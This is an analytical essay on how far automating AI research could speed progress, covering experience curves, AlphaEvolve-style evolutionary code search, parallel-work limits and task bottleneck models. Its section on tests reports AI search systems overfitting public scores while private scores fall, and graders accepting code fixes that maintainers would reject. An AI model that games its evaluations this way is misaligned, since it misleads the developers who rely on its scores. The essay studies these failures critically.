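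Automated AI research would make the predictions of Wright's law and Moore's law diverge. If AI agents doubled total experience every year instead of every five years, Wright's law would predict a 20% fall in cost each year, while Moore's law would still predict 20% every five years. Hopes that automation will speed up progress mostly rest on something closer to Wright's law, in which effort drives improvement. That is plausible, but the record of the 62 technologies provides little evidence for it over Moore's law, because hardly any of them had a sudden jump in experience. Researchers also disagree about how to measure experience. The number of units produced may be a fair measure for aircraft, but the number of experiments seems more relevant to AI research.

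### Why linked parts slow improvement

In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009, published in *PNAS* in 2011), McNerney, Farmer and colleagues proposed an explanation for these curves that counts trials directly. They imagined a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost. An inventor picks a component at random and changes it, which gives new random costs to that component and every component that depends on it. If the combined cost of these components falls, the inventor keeps the change, and otherwise goes back to the old version.

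In the simplest case, there is one component, and each trial draws a new cost for it between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. When the current cost is 0.1, one trial in ten yields a lower cost, but at 0.01 only one in a hundred does. Each success halves the cost on average, but the next success then takes about twice as many trials, so doubling the total number of trials halves the cost.

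Links between components make success much rarer. If every change affects three components, all three get new costs at once, and their total has to come out lower. When the combined cost has fallen by half, the chance of another improvement is only one eighth of what it was. In general, cost falls as the number of trials raised to the power −α, where

α = 1 / (γd)

Here d is the number of components that change together, including the one the inventor picked, and γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to improve a single component. With γ at 1 and d at 3, α is one third. Doubling the trials then multiplies the cost by 2^−⅓, or about 0.79, which is close to the 80% typical of the historical data. The table shows how quickly progress gets harder as d increases, with γ at 1.

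| Components that change together | Cost after twice the trials | Trials to halve the cost | Trials to cut the cost tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many | 10 times as many |
| 3 | 79% | 8 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
| 6 | 89% | 64 times as many | 1,000,000 times as many |

The total number of components doesn't affect the long-run rate of improvement. A machine with a thousand parts can improve as fast as one with ten if each part affects the same small number of others. This is another reason to follow von Hippel's advice on where to divide a project.

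In most real designs, some components are linked to more of the other components than others are. The component that is hardest to improve then makes up a growing share of the total cost, and progress comes in occasional jumps separated by long pauses. Researchers might easily conclude during such a pause that their technology had reached a limit.

The match with the historical 80% is encouraging but weak evidence, because nobody has a good way to measure γ separately and many combinations of γ and d give the same exponent. Comparing the designs of many technologies with their rates of improvement, as McNerney and colleagues suggested, would be a stronger test.

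If AI research followed this model with an exponent of one third, automation would reduce costs less than its speed suggests. A laboratory that had run 1,000 trials would need 7,000 more to halve its costs, and another 56,000 to halve them again. Running experiments ten times faster would help, but the laboratory would use up that advantage fairly soon.

McNerney and colleagues recognised that real inventors don't guess at random. Someone who understands the technology and remembers what failed should do better. Automated methods already beat random guessing, at least for choosing the settings of a training run, such as how fast a model adjusts its parameters. The simplest method tries every combination of settings in a grid. Newer methods use the results so far to choose the next trial, which often cuts the resources needed for a search tenfold or more, according to *The Reality of Recursive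 Improvement*. So automation might move a laboratory along the curve faster and also change the curve itself, by an amount that depends on how well AI guesses.

### Programs that search for better programs

The clearest example of trial and revision by AI is AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a loop that needs very little human input once it starts. A person supplies a first program, which can be crude, and a second program that scores any attempt. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier attempt from its database and gives it to a language model, along with other attempts and their scores. The model suggests changes to the code. AlphaEvolve runs the new version, scores it, saves it and starts again.

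Novikov and colleagues applied the loop to more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969.

The guesses were far from random. FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, typically needed millions of suggestions from small language models to improve 10 or 20 lines of code. AlphaEvolve used stronger models and needed thousands of suggestions to improve programs of up to several hundred lines. The problems weren't identical, so these figures don't show exactly how much the guesses improved, but Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve performed better with better models. An experience curve that counted only trials would miss this improvement.

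AlphaEvolve has also been used to improve AI development itself. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, report that it recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity through better scheduling. It also made one piece of the software that trains Google's Gemini models 23% faster, but this shortened training by only 1%, since most of the training time was spent on other parts of the process. In May 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) reported further gains, including a 20% cut in unnecessary writing to storage in one of Google's main databases. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. A 1% saving is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but it does little to bring the next model sooner. Klarna's speedup was much larger, possibly in part because earlier engineers had left more to improve.

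Other groups have since built their own versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes one that anyone can run and modify. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies the same kind of loop to a problem about filling a grid with as many ones as possible while avoiding certain patterns. The paper also mentions TTT-Discover, which retrains the language model on the problem as it searches, whereas AlphaEvolve leaves the model unchanged and keeps what it learns in its database.

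Another successor, DeepEvolve, searches the existing literature before it writes code. It does so because, according to *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), a shortage of good ideas can hold back these loops in broader areas of science. This step is consistent with Kline and Rosenberg's account, and the carburettor designer also searched existing knowledge before starting any new research.

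*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 searches, each lasting 100 rounds, in which four evolutionary coding systems worked on mathematical problems and programming contests. A typical search had a few large successes separated by long stretches without progress. In the contest searches, the best program usually appeared about halfway through and was only about four successful revisions away from the starting program. Most of the other attempts did not lead to a better program.

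Much of the work was repetition. About 30% of the lines of code the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier, and this share grew during almost every search. The systems also spent most of their effort on adjusting numbers and making other small refinements, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise the score. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of the mathematical searches and adjusted only their numbers, using a standard method that needed 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the result matched or beat the best program from the whole search.

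This suggests the language models contributed mainly by finding a good structure, and a cheaper method could have done much of the later work. It also suggests these loops fall between McNerney's random inventor and an expert who remembers every failure. The waste may not last, because the models in the study were weaker than the best ones available by late 2026, and developers could prevent some repetition by showing the model what it had already deleted.

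### What the loop needs from a test

At the end of every AlphaEvolve round, a program calculates a score without human help. Novikov told VentureBeat, in *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, that the team looks for problems with clear evaluators because they allow "fast and reliable feedback loops". This requirement excludes tasks that require a person to run experiments by hand. AI research meets it more easily than most fields because a computer can run most of its experiments, though many are still slow.

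AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to test each suggestion. A single machine could run fewer than 90 such tests a year, so AlphaEvolve spreads each test across many machines, which leaves the total computing time unchanged. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that when every test has a fixed time limit, the computing needed for testing grows in direct proportion to the number of suggestions. A model that suggests ideas ten times faster therefore needs ten times as much computing power for its tests.

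Testing in stages can reduce the computing needed. AlphaEvolve, for example, can try each program on easy cases first and move only the promising ones to harder cases. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 ideas and a full test of each takes 100 hours of computing, for a total of 100,000 hours. If a one-hour test first selects the best 100, the total falls to 11,000 hours. This works only if the short test predicts the results of the full test well. If it ranks ideas no better than chance, the 1,000 hours spent on short tests are wasted, because the laboratory could have picked 100 ideas at random.

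AI laboratories often try an idea on a small model before a large one, hoping the result will carry over. Sometimes it doesn't, as when Anthropic's agents found a method of supervision that didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Drug developers have the same problem with laboratory tests that poorly predict how patients will respond.

A poor test does more harm when the research loop runs faster. If a researcher tests ten equally good ideas, and the test's random error is typically about one point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. If an AI system tests 1,000 such ideas, the highest score will be about 3.2 points too high. The system then reports a larger improvement than the researcher, although neither has found a better idea. Retesting the top-scoring idea would expose this error, because the idea is unlikely to get such a lucky score again.

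Repetition doesn't help when a test measures the wrong thing. Kline and Rosenberg's example was Concorde, which was superb on speed, the measure its engineers cared about most. It crossed the Atlantic in about half the time of a Boeing 747, but used at least 15 times as much fuel per passenger mile, and few people would pay for the difference. An automated search has no basis for detecting a mistake like this unless someone includes fuel use in the score.

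Pelleriti and colleagues found such failures in the programming contests. The systems could see their scores on public tests, but the organisers used a private set for the final judging. For two of the four systems, public scores rose while private scores fell on at least 30% of the problems on which the researchers checked them. On one problem, the system ShinkaEvolve raised its public score but lost 1,610 points on the contest's private rating scale. Another system, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606 points on the same problem, so how misleading the public score was depended on the search method as well as the test.

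In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that this problem limits what automated AI research can achieve. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. If an AI system improves itself against benchmarks while cut off from the rest of the economy, Reed expects it to get better mainly at benchmarks. In one example, human maintainers would reject almost half of the software fixes that automatic graders accepted on SWE-Bench, a popular test of coding ability. The graders check whether a fix works, but maintainers also have to keep working with the code afterwards.

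Reed doubts that better simulations will be enough to teach AI most skills. A simulated market can't include what customers want if nobody knows that yet, and the customers themselves may find out only when they see the product. On this view, AI will have to learn most skills by doing real work for real people, which takes time.

Reed's argument is convincing for a skill such as running a company, where success may take years to show, but less so for many parts of AI research. If a training program produces an equally good model in half the time, the laboratory has a real improvement regardless of benchmark scores. Laboratories also get feedback from the market, because their products have many users who complain when a model fails. This feedback can inform the next design, though it is slow compared with a loop that gets a score in an hour.

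Automated AI research will therefore probably speed up unevenly, moving fastest on goals that a computer can measure directly, such as the speed of a program, and more slowly on qualities such as good judgement, which people recognise mostly through use. Laboratories can reduce the risk of fooling themselves by keeping some tests hidden from the search, as the contest organisers did. But a hidden test becomes less reliable with use, because each time developers use it to choose between two models, they select partly for whatever the test gets wrong. After enough rounds they need a new one.

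## How much research can be done at the same time

A laboratory that can't make its rounds of trial and revision much shorter can still run many of them at the same time. With AI, laboratories have more reason to do this, because copying a model is much easier than educating another scientist. But in most fields, doubling the number of researchers brings less than twice the progress. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and floor space can double its output by doing everything twice. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that this isn't guaranteed in research, because a second copy of the same blueprint is worth almost nothing.

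In the idea production function, λ measures the size of this shortfall but not its cause. Researchers duplicate one another's work, spend time coordinating, and wait for results they need to continue. AI could reduce any one of these losses without reducing the others.

### Duplication, coordination and waiting

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Such collisions become more common as a field fills up. Suppose a field has M equally promising ideas, and each of n researchers picks one without knowing what the others have picked. On average, they try this many different ideas:

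M · (1 − (1 − 1/M)^n)

If there are 100 ideas, ten researchers try between nine and ten of them, so they waste very little effort. A hundred researchers try about 63. Another hundred bring the total to about 87, so they add little more than a third as much as the first hundred.

Researchers could avoid most of this duplication by telling one another their plans, but that takes time too. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, described this problem in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). His observation that adding people to a late software project makes it later is now called Brooks's law. Busy colleagues have to train the newcomers, and everyone has more people to keep informed. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of ten has 45 pairs and a team of 100 has 4,950.

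Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of that with each colleague. A team of ten has 355 hours left for its own work, and a team of 40 has 820. A team of 80 has only 40, the same as one person working alone. Real organisations avoid this by limiting who has to talk to whom, which is easiest when the project splits into nearly independent parts. So Brooks's law fits a rushed or badly divided project better than it fits research in general.

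Waiting for earlier results is harder to avoid. Brooks's example was pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it. A laboratory with enough machines can finish 100 independent one-week experiments in a week, but if each experiment depends on the result of the one before, they take almost two years. Trammell calls this serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps that have to happen in order. Neither better communication nor more staff can shorten it.

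### The case for parallel projects

The economist Richard Nelson made the opposite case in a 1961 paper on parallel research and development. He argued that when nobody can tell in advance which design will work best, an organisation should often start several, learn from the early results, and drop all but the most promising. This makes most sense when the early stages are cheap compared with full development and reveal a lot about the final result. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project simultaneously pursued several ways to produce material for an atomic bomb because its leaders did not know which would succeed.

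Parallel attempts also have diminishing returns. Suppose the quality of finished designs is normally distributed with a standard deviation of ten points. On average, the best of two designs will be 5.6 points better than a single design, the best of ten about 15 points better, and the best of 100 about 25 points better, so the last 90 designs add only about ten points.

AI research meets Nelson's conditions fairly well. Theory predicts little, and a test on a small model costs much less than a full training run. OpenAI used a similar strategy when it had groups of agents pursue opposite answers to the Navier–Stokes problem. Nelson's argument supports making several attempts at an uncertain step, but it doesn't show that a laboratory could make good use of a million.

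### Trammell's ceiling on parallel work

Trammell, who leads economics research at Epoch AI, thinks the standard growth models go wrong when the number of researchers becomes very large. These models allow for diminishing returns, but they put no upper limit on the speed of progress. With λ at 0.6, for example, a million times as many researchers would do a year's work in about two hours. Trammell finds this implausible, arguing that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

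Trammell's model therefore adds a second quantity, parallelization technology, which covers whatever helps researchers divide their work, do it simultaneously and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could test many changes at once without stopping production. So would software that coordinates a team of AI agents. If R is the raw research input and P is the amount that this technology can put to use, then

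effective research input = the smaller of R and P

and this replaces R in the idea production function. A laboratory with enough AI for 1,000 researchers but the means to coordinate only 100 gains nothing from another 1,000. It would gain more from better coordination.

What happens after automation depends on how quickly P grows, and Trammell distinguishes three cases. If P grows at least as fast as research input, the ceiling makes no difference, and the standard prediction of an intelligence explosion stands. If P grows more slowly than research input but faster than the technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

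A simple example shows how far apart these cases are. Suppose each doubling of software quality makes the next doubling require twice as much research. Suppose it also quadruples the raw research input, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and each is twice as productive. If R and P start out equal and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take:

| When software doubles, P | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
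|---|---|---|---|
| quadruples | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| triples | 8 months | 5.3 months | 3.6 months |
| doubles | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |

If the pattern never changed, software would improve without limit within 24 months in the first row and within 36 months in the second, though real software would reach some limit first. In the third row, software would keep doubling once a year.

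Past growth rates can't show which row applies. Trammell thinks that laboratories have usually been short of researchers and equipment rather than ways to use them together. If so, the historical record shows how progress responds to more research before P becomes a limit, but not where that limit lies. The record could still rule out an explosion if it showed that software had improved more slowly than research input grew, because AI that improved its own software on fixed hardware would then not keep accelerating in either model. But Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that software has probably improved faster than research input grew, which leaves all three of Trammell's cases open.

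The model probably draws the line between useful and useless researchers too sharply. When a team is too large to coordinate with another researcher, that researcher can still work alone and occasionally find something the team missed. Also, P limits only one of the ways automation could speed up research. Trammell notes that AI researchers could become more intelligent, and that they presumably won't leave to found a rival company.

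AI researchers could also think faster. Forethought calculated that 30 times as many researchers would multiply the pace of software progress by 2.8, while the same number of researchers thinking 30 times faster would multiply it by 5.5. In this calculation, only the extra researchers lose time to duplication and coordination.

### Experiments and training runs

Trammell considers whether a laboratory with enough chips could try every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. With today's technology, a device that stored them all would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to learn from some experiments before they choose others.

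Each experiment also includes steps that must happen in sequence. Training adjusts a model in many small steps, each starting from the parameters the previous step produced. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that some computations, including many in mathematical reasoning and physical simulation, are inherently sequential in this way. Extra processors let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but making any one experiment much shorter requires faster chips or a better method.

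The longest wait is for training a full-sized model, which can take three months or more. If each generation of AI researchers has to design and train its successor from scratch, even brilliant researchers could produce only a few generations a year. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this would slow an acceleration. It starts from a rough estimate that software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training also has to take half as long. A laboratory can halve training time by using one doubling in training efficiency to finish sooner rather than build a better model. The pace then doubles after every six doublings of software instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

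The delay is longer if automation arrives suddenly. In a second calculation, Forethought assumed that AI took over all the research while training runs still took 100 days. Software improved without limit after about 16 months, compared with about five months if no retraining was necessary. With initial training runs of 30 days, retraining roughly doubled the time instead of tripling it. The 20% estimate is lower because it assumes laboratories have already shortened their training runs as progress sped up.

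Both calculations assume that doubling efficiency can halve the length of a training run. This may be too optimistic, and Forethought acknowledges that retraining could cause a much longer delay if laboratories can't spread the work across enough chips at once. The same limit on parallel work that Trammell describes could therefore undermine the main way around the retraining problem.

Developers can also avoid full retraining by improving a finished model with better instructions, better tools or a short round of extra training, and they may learn to replace parts of a model without starting again. They can also divide some later stages of training, as Cohere did with its six specialists. If a laboratory does have to retrain, it can use part of the gain from better methods to shorten the run. For example, with a 30-fold gain in efficiency, it could cut training time to a third and still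 have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. Companies also choose long runs partly because they lose fairly little by waiting, which would change if models became outdated within weeks.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, find no direct evidence of to what extent time-consuming steps would hold back automated research, and consider it unclear how much the workarounds can help. Because of the workarounds, retraining is more likely to delay an acceleration than to prevent one. A delay of several months would still matter a great deal to anyone who had to prepare for the result.

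### A workforce of copies

Forethought estimated in 2025 that the computing power needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. These copies should be easier to coordinate than people. They have the same parameters and can start with the same background documents, so they don't need the weeks of training that newcomers needed on the late projects Brooks described. They can also share code and complete experiment logs. Trammell expects the switch from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together, but there would still be a limit.

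Copies of an AI model can share information easily, but they don't always use it well. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were divided among them. Groups of copies of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Human groups make the same mistake, because they tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

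Copies also tend to have the same ideas. When 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents were free to build anything impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. If every agent preferred the same ten of the 100 promising ideas in the earlier example, the other 90 would remain untried no matter how many agents were added. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

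This seems easier to fix in AI than in people. A laboratory can give each agent a different brief, use models from several companies, or train copies to think differently. Even dividing the subjects among agents helps. In autoresearch, a system built by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a single agent repeatedly tries to improve a small training program. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a group of agents that worked on the same program and formed separate teams for the model's design, its training schedule and its optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. They needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took the single agent 65. Starting from an already well-tuned program, the teams found seven further improvements, while the single agent found none in 100 attempts. It kept adjusting the same settings and never proposed the first change that worked for the teams. Fortune (2026)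 reports that Karpathy also wants autoresearch to emulate a research community instead of a single PhD student.

### What happens when teams of agents grow

Trammell suggests measuring the ceiling directly. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem and see how much progress each group made in a fixed time. They could then find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicated work or got in each other's way, and test whether better coordination tools moved that point. One suitable problem is training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. A public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, already keeps records for this.

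Progress also slows as a problem gets harder, which is difficult to separate from the effect of working in parallel. METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, and that price may well rise as the record falls. Comparing 100 agents working for a day with one agent working for 100 days could separate the two effects. Both would start from the same record and do the same amount of work, so a worse result from the 100 agents would show how much progress is lost by working in parallel.

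Nobody seems to have directly tested how progress changes with the number of agents working at the same time. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents spent two weeks on a version of the speedrun and made about 10,000 training runs. The better one cut the number of training steps from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930. This shows that agents can make progress on the problem, but the number of agents did not vary.

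The closest substitute is the study by Wang and colleagues, which also tested teams of up to 100 agents. On all four problems where they tried such large teams, a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Wang and colleagues think that agents copy one another's best solutions, which helps a small team but makes a large one settle on a single approach too early. They had only one to five runs for each of the larger team sizes. In the biggest teams, the forum's index showed only the newest and unread posts, so a better forum might have helped.

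Across all 12 problems, ten teams of ten agents scored 27% higher on average than 100 agents working independently. Doubling the number of independent agents also had a limited effect, since 50 achieved at least 81% of the improvement that 100 did. Wang and colleagues explain the teams' advantage with the same arithmetic as Nelson's parallel projects, in which the best of several attempts depends on the average attempt and the number of attempts. Cooperation raises the average, and separate teams provide several chances at an unusually good result. On a problem about classifying the points in a network, the average agent scored 52, the best of ten independent agents typically scored 69, and the average team of ten scored 79.

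Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, found larger gains. Their agents shared a log, and each had to claim a different approach before starting. On a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, three communicating agents solved as many games as 13 independent ones, and five solved as many as 33. The gains came from only a few of the 25 games, and most of the others were too hard for the model with or without communication. Communication did not help when agents had little computing power or no reliable way to tell whether they were making progress. The lack of a reliable way to judge progress matters for AI research, where a small experiment can give a misleading result.

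Some apparent gains from teamwork may come only from using more text. Anthropic found in 2025 that the amount of text its agents processed explained 80% of the differences in their performance on a test of web research. When 45 of its agents later searched for security flaws together, they found far more than agents working separately, but about as many per unit of text when both searched the same code. In the puzzle games, five communicating agents used nearly twice as much text as five independent ones. But independent agents would have needed about five times as much text as the team to match its success, so the extra text doesn't explain that result.

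In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (2026) tested 180 arrangements of agents and concluded that coordination greatly improves performance on tasks that agents can do in parallel but harms it on tasks whose steps must happen in order.

In a small test, Wang and colleagues also compared adding agents with adding time. On the network problem, giving a single agent 12 hours instead of six raised the average score by less than one point, while having two agents work together for six hours raised it by more than five. This is the reverse of what Forethought's calculation would suggest, since a faster agent in effect gets more working time before the deadline. The result covers only one problem and a fairly small model that soon stopped producing new ideas, but it suggests that speed helps less when an agent can't make good use of extra time.

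These studies show the limit on parallel work for particular teams. Trammell's three cases depend on how quickly that limit rises, and the best evidence on that comes from an Anthropic experiment in which groups of agents built a computer game. Anthropic varied the model and the size of the group, from 10 to 80 agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of the agents' changes that were merged into the shared program fell steeply as the group grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview kept the share high, mostly because each agent stayed in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high share with real work on common code. Coordination improved rapidly from one model to another closely related one, but every group produced a bad game.

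## How the slowest steps limit the whole

Better coordination lets more agents work at once, but it doesn't shorten a step that none of them can speed up. Suppose a research project takes eight weeks of coding and analysis and two weeks of waiting for a training run. If AI does the coding and analysis ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 weeks instead of ten. At 100 times faster, it takes 2.08 weeks, and speeding up the coding and analysis further can't bring it below two.

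Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to show how little extra processors could add to a computer's speed. If p is the share of the time that an improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that part becomes, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the example p is 0.8, so the speed-up can never exceed a factor of five. Making the work ten times faster already speeds up the project by a factor of 3.6, and the training run then takes up 71% of the project's time. The law also explains why AlphaEvolve cut Google's training time by only 1%. The software it sped up must have taken up about a twentieth of that time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved only about 5%.

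A laboratory can do better than Amdahl's law predicts, because the law assumes that the steps stay the same and that nobody moves resources from the fast ones to the slow ones. If AI takes over the coding, the programmers can do other work, and the money saved can pay for more chips.

### Jones's model

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones models a research project as many tasks, each done by either people or machines. Machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The project's managers spend a fixed budget in whatever way brings the fastest progress. The effect of AI then depends on the share of tasks that machines perform, how productive the machines are at those tasks, and θ (theta), which measures how strongly the tasks depend on one another.

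If r is the output of a task, the total research input is

R = (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

When θ is 1, this is an ordinary average, so excellent work on one task makes up for poor work on another. As θ falls, the weakest tasks count for more. Suppose two tasks each have an output of 1, and a machine raises one of them to 100. R rises to 50.5 if θ is 1 and to 10 if θ is 0, but only to 1.98 if θ is −1. In that last case, R can't exceed 2 however good the machine gets. Amdahl's law corresponds to θ = −1, with the speeds of a computer's parts in place of task outputs.

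Jones often sets θ at −1 and, based on American and OECD figures, puts machines at one third of research spending. With these values, if machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research would progress 2.25 times as fast, the product of two 1.5-fold gains. The first follows from Amdahl's law, since removing a third of what slows research makes it 1.5 times as fast. The second arises because the machines' tasks would no longer cost anything, so the laboratory could afford 1.5 times as many people.

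Even this overstates AI's contribution, because much of the non-labour spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments. If AI does only half of the machine tasks but is infinitely good at them, progress is 1.44 times as fast.

The ceiling rises quickly when machines also take over tasks from people. Let s be the machines' original share of spending and h the share of today's human tasks that people keep. With infinitely good machines, the greatest possible speed-up is

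(1 / (h(1 − s)))^(1 − 1/θ)

With s at one third, this gives the following ceilings:

| Share of human tasks that machines take over | θ = −0.5 | θ = −1 | θ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 times | 2.25 times | 1.8 times |
| 25% | 8 times | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| 90% | 3,375 times | 225 times | 58 times |

So the share of tasks that AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them. Jones asks what it would take to speed up progress tenfold, again with θ at −1 and with machines doing half of all tasks at the start. Unless AI takes over about half of the human tasks, no level of ability is enough. If it takes over 60% of those tasks, machines have to become about 100 times as productive, and at 80% about ten times is enough. Jones applies this to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" predicted by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Millions of such geniuses would fall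 short of a tenfold speed-up if people still had to do more than half of their present tasks.

Automating more tasks doesn't help much either if the machines are mediocre. In the same example, making machines 100 times better at the tasks they already do roughly doubles the pace of progress. Using today's machines for 90% of the tasks humans now do also roughly doubles it. Doing both makes progress about 59 times as fast.

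These figures describe the first effect of a sudden improvement, before any change in how hard the remaining ideas are to find. Applying them to AI laboratories also requires care. For example, the 26% of Anthropic's research work that Claude led is not comparable with the 25% in the table, because Jones counts only tasks that machines do without people.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

The table shows how much depends on θ, but nobody has measured it for AI research. The broadest evidence comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, which estimated how team members' abilities combine to produce results in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Jones reports that θ was below zero in every field, with a median of about −1. At that value, two researchers rated 10 and 2 perform like a pair rated 3.3 each, although their ordinary average is 6.

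This is good evidence that strong colleagues don't fully make up for weak ones, but it is less direct evidence about automation, because the differences were between people. Members of a team usually share tasks and can correct one another's mistakes, whereas better code review can't make up for a laboratory's shortage of chips. Differences in people's abilities are also much smaller than the improvements Jones considers, so applying the estimate to machines that are 100 times better goes well beyond the data. Jones thinks the same principles apply to machines, which is reasonable but untested.

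Jones also points to tools that already far surpass people. Inverting the matrix for one large statistical regression would take an economist a lifetime by hand and takes a computer a minute, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. Telescopes and microscopes improved on human eyesight by a similar degree. The AI system AlphaFold did the same for predicting protein structure, but it did not transform the speed of drug design as a whole.

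These examples make a θ well above zero hard to believe, but they probably overstate the bottlenecks a little. Before computers, economists avoided questions that needed huge matrices, so computers vastly sped up a task they rarely did. The computer was valuable partly because economists could ask new questions. New tools can also create new work for people. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall on particle physics, where computers transformed several key tasks and people still do a large share of the important ones.

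Researchers could measure θ directly by dividing a project into tasks, varying the quality of the work on some of them, and seeing how much the final result changed. Jones suggests starting from benchmarks such as PaperBench, which splits the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks that can be graded separately. No one has done this yet, so models of AI and economic growth typically use values equivalent to a θ between −1 and −0.5, taken largely from data on how companies across the economy substitute machines for workers.

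### When the human share keeps shrinking

In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the tasks that only people can do limit research, however efficient AI becomes at the others. This limit rises as AI takes over more tasks. With θ at −1, research can reach at most 100 times what the same people would achieve without AI if they keep 10% of all tasks, and at most 10,000 times if they keep 1%.

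These limits are high because everyone moves to the tasks that still need people. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers would have all 1,000 working on the last 1% of tasks. That may be realistic for checking results, but not for a decision one person has to make, such as which of two models to train next. If people can't move and each task needs its own fixed share of work, a human share of 1% limits research to 100 times its original level.

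Tadepalli estimates how fast the human share is shrinking using METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon of the best systems has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. METR's tasks also provide an estimate of how much work consists of long tasks, which implies that each doubling automates about 60% of what people still do. The human share therefore seems to be falling fast enough to keep raising the ceiling. In 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, the tighter limit was how fast AI became more efficient, which determines how many AI researchers a fixed set of chips can run.

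This calculation assumes that an AI system with a horizon of eight hours can do every task that takes a person less than eight hours. Some short tasks may still be hard to automate. A senior researcher might need ten minutes to recognise that an exciting result is a measurement error, and a month of work could have to wait for that check. METR's tasks also come with clear measures of success, which many research decisions lack.

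AI can also improve some parts of the technology faster than others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that depends on two kinds of algorithm, only one of which AI can improve. If each kind uses half of the computing power needed for training, making one ten times as efficient reduces the total by 45%, and even eliminating that half would reduce it by only 50%. The laboratory would see a burst of progress followed by a slowdown, unless AI also learned to improve the other kind. Cunningham and colleagues expect such bursts because AI will probably be best at improvements that are easy to verify. Some of those improvements are limited in size. For example, software that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast.

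### Whether labour can replace computing power

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which may be the most important bottleneck in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to final training runs.

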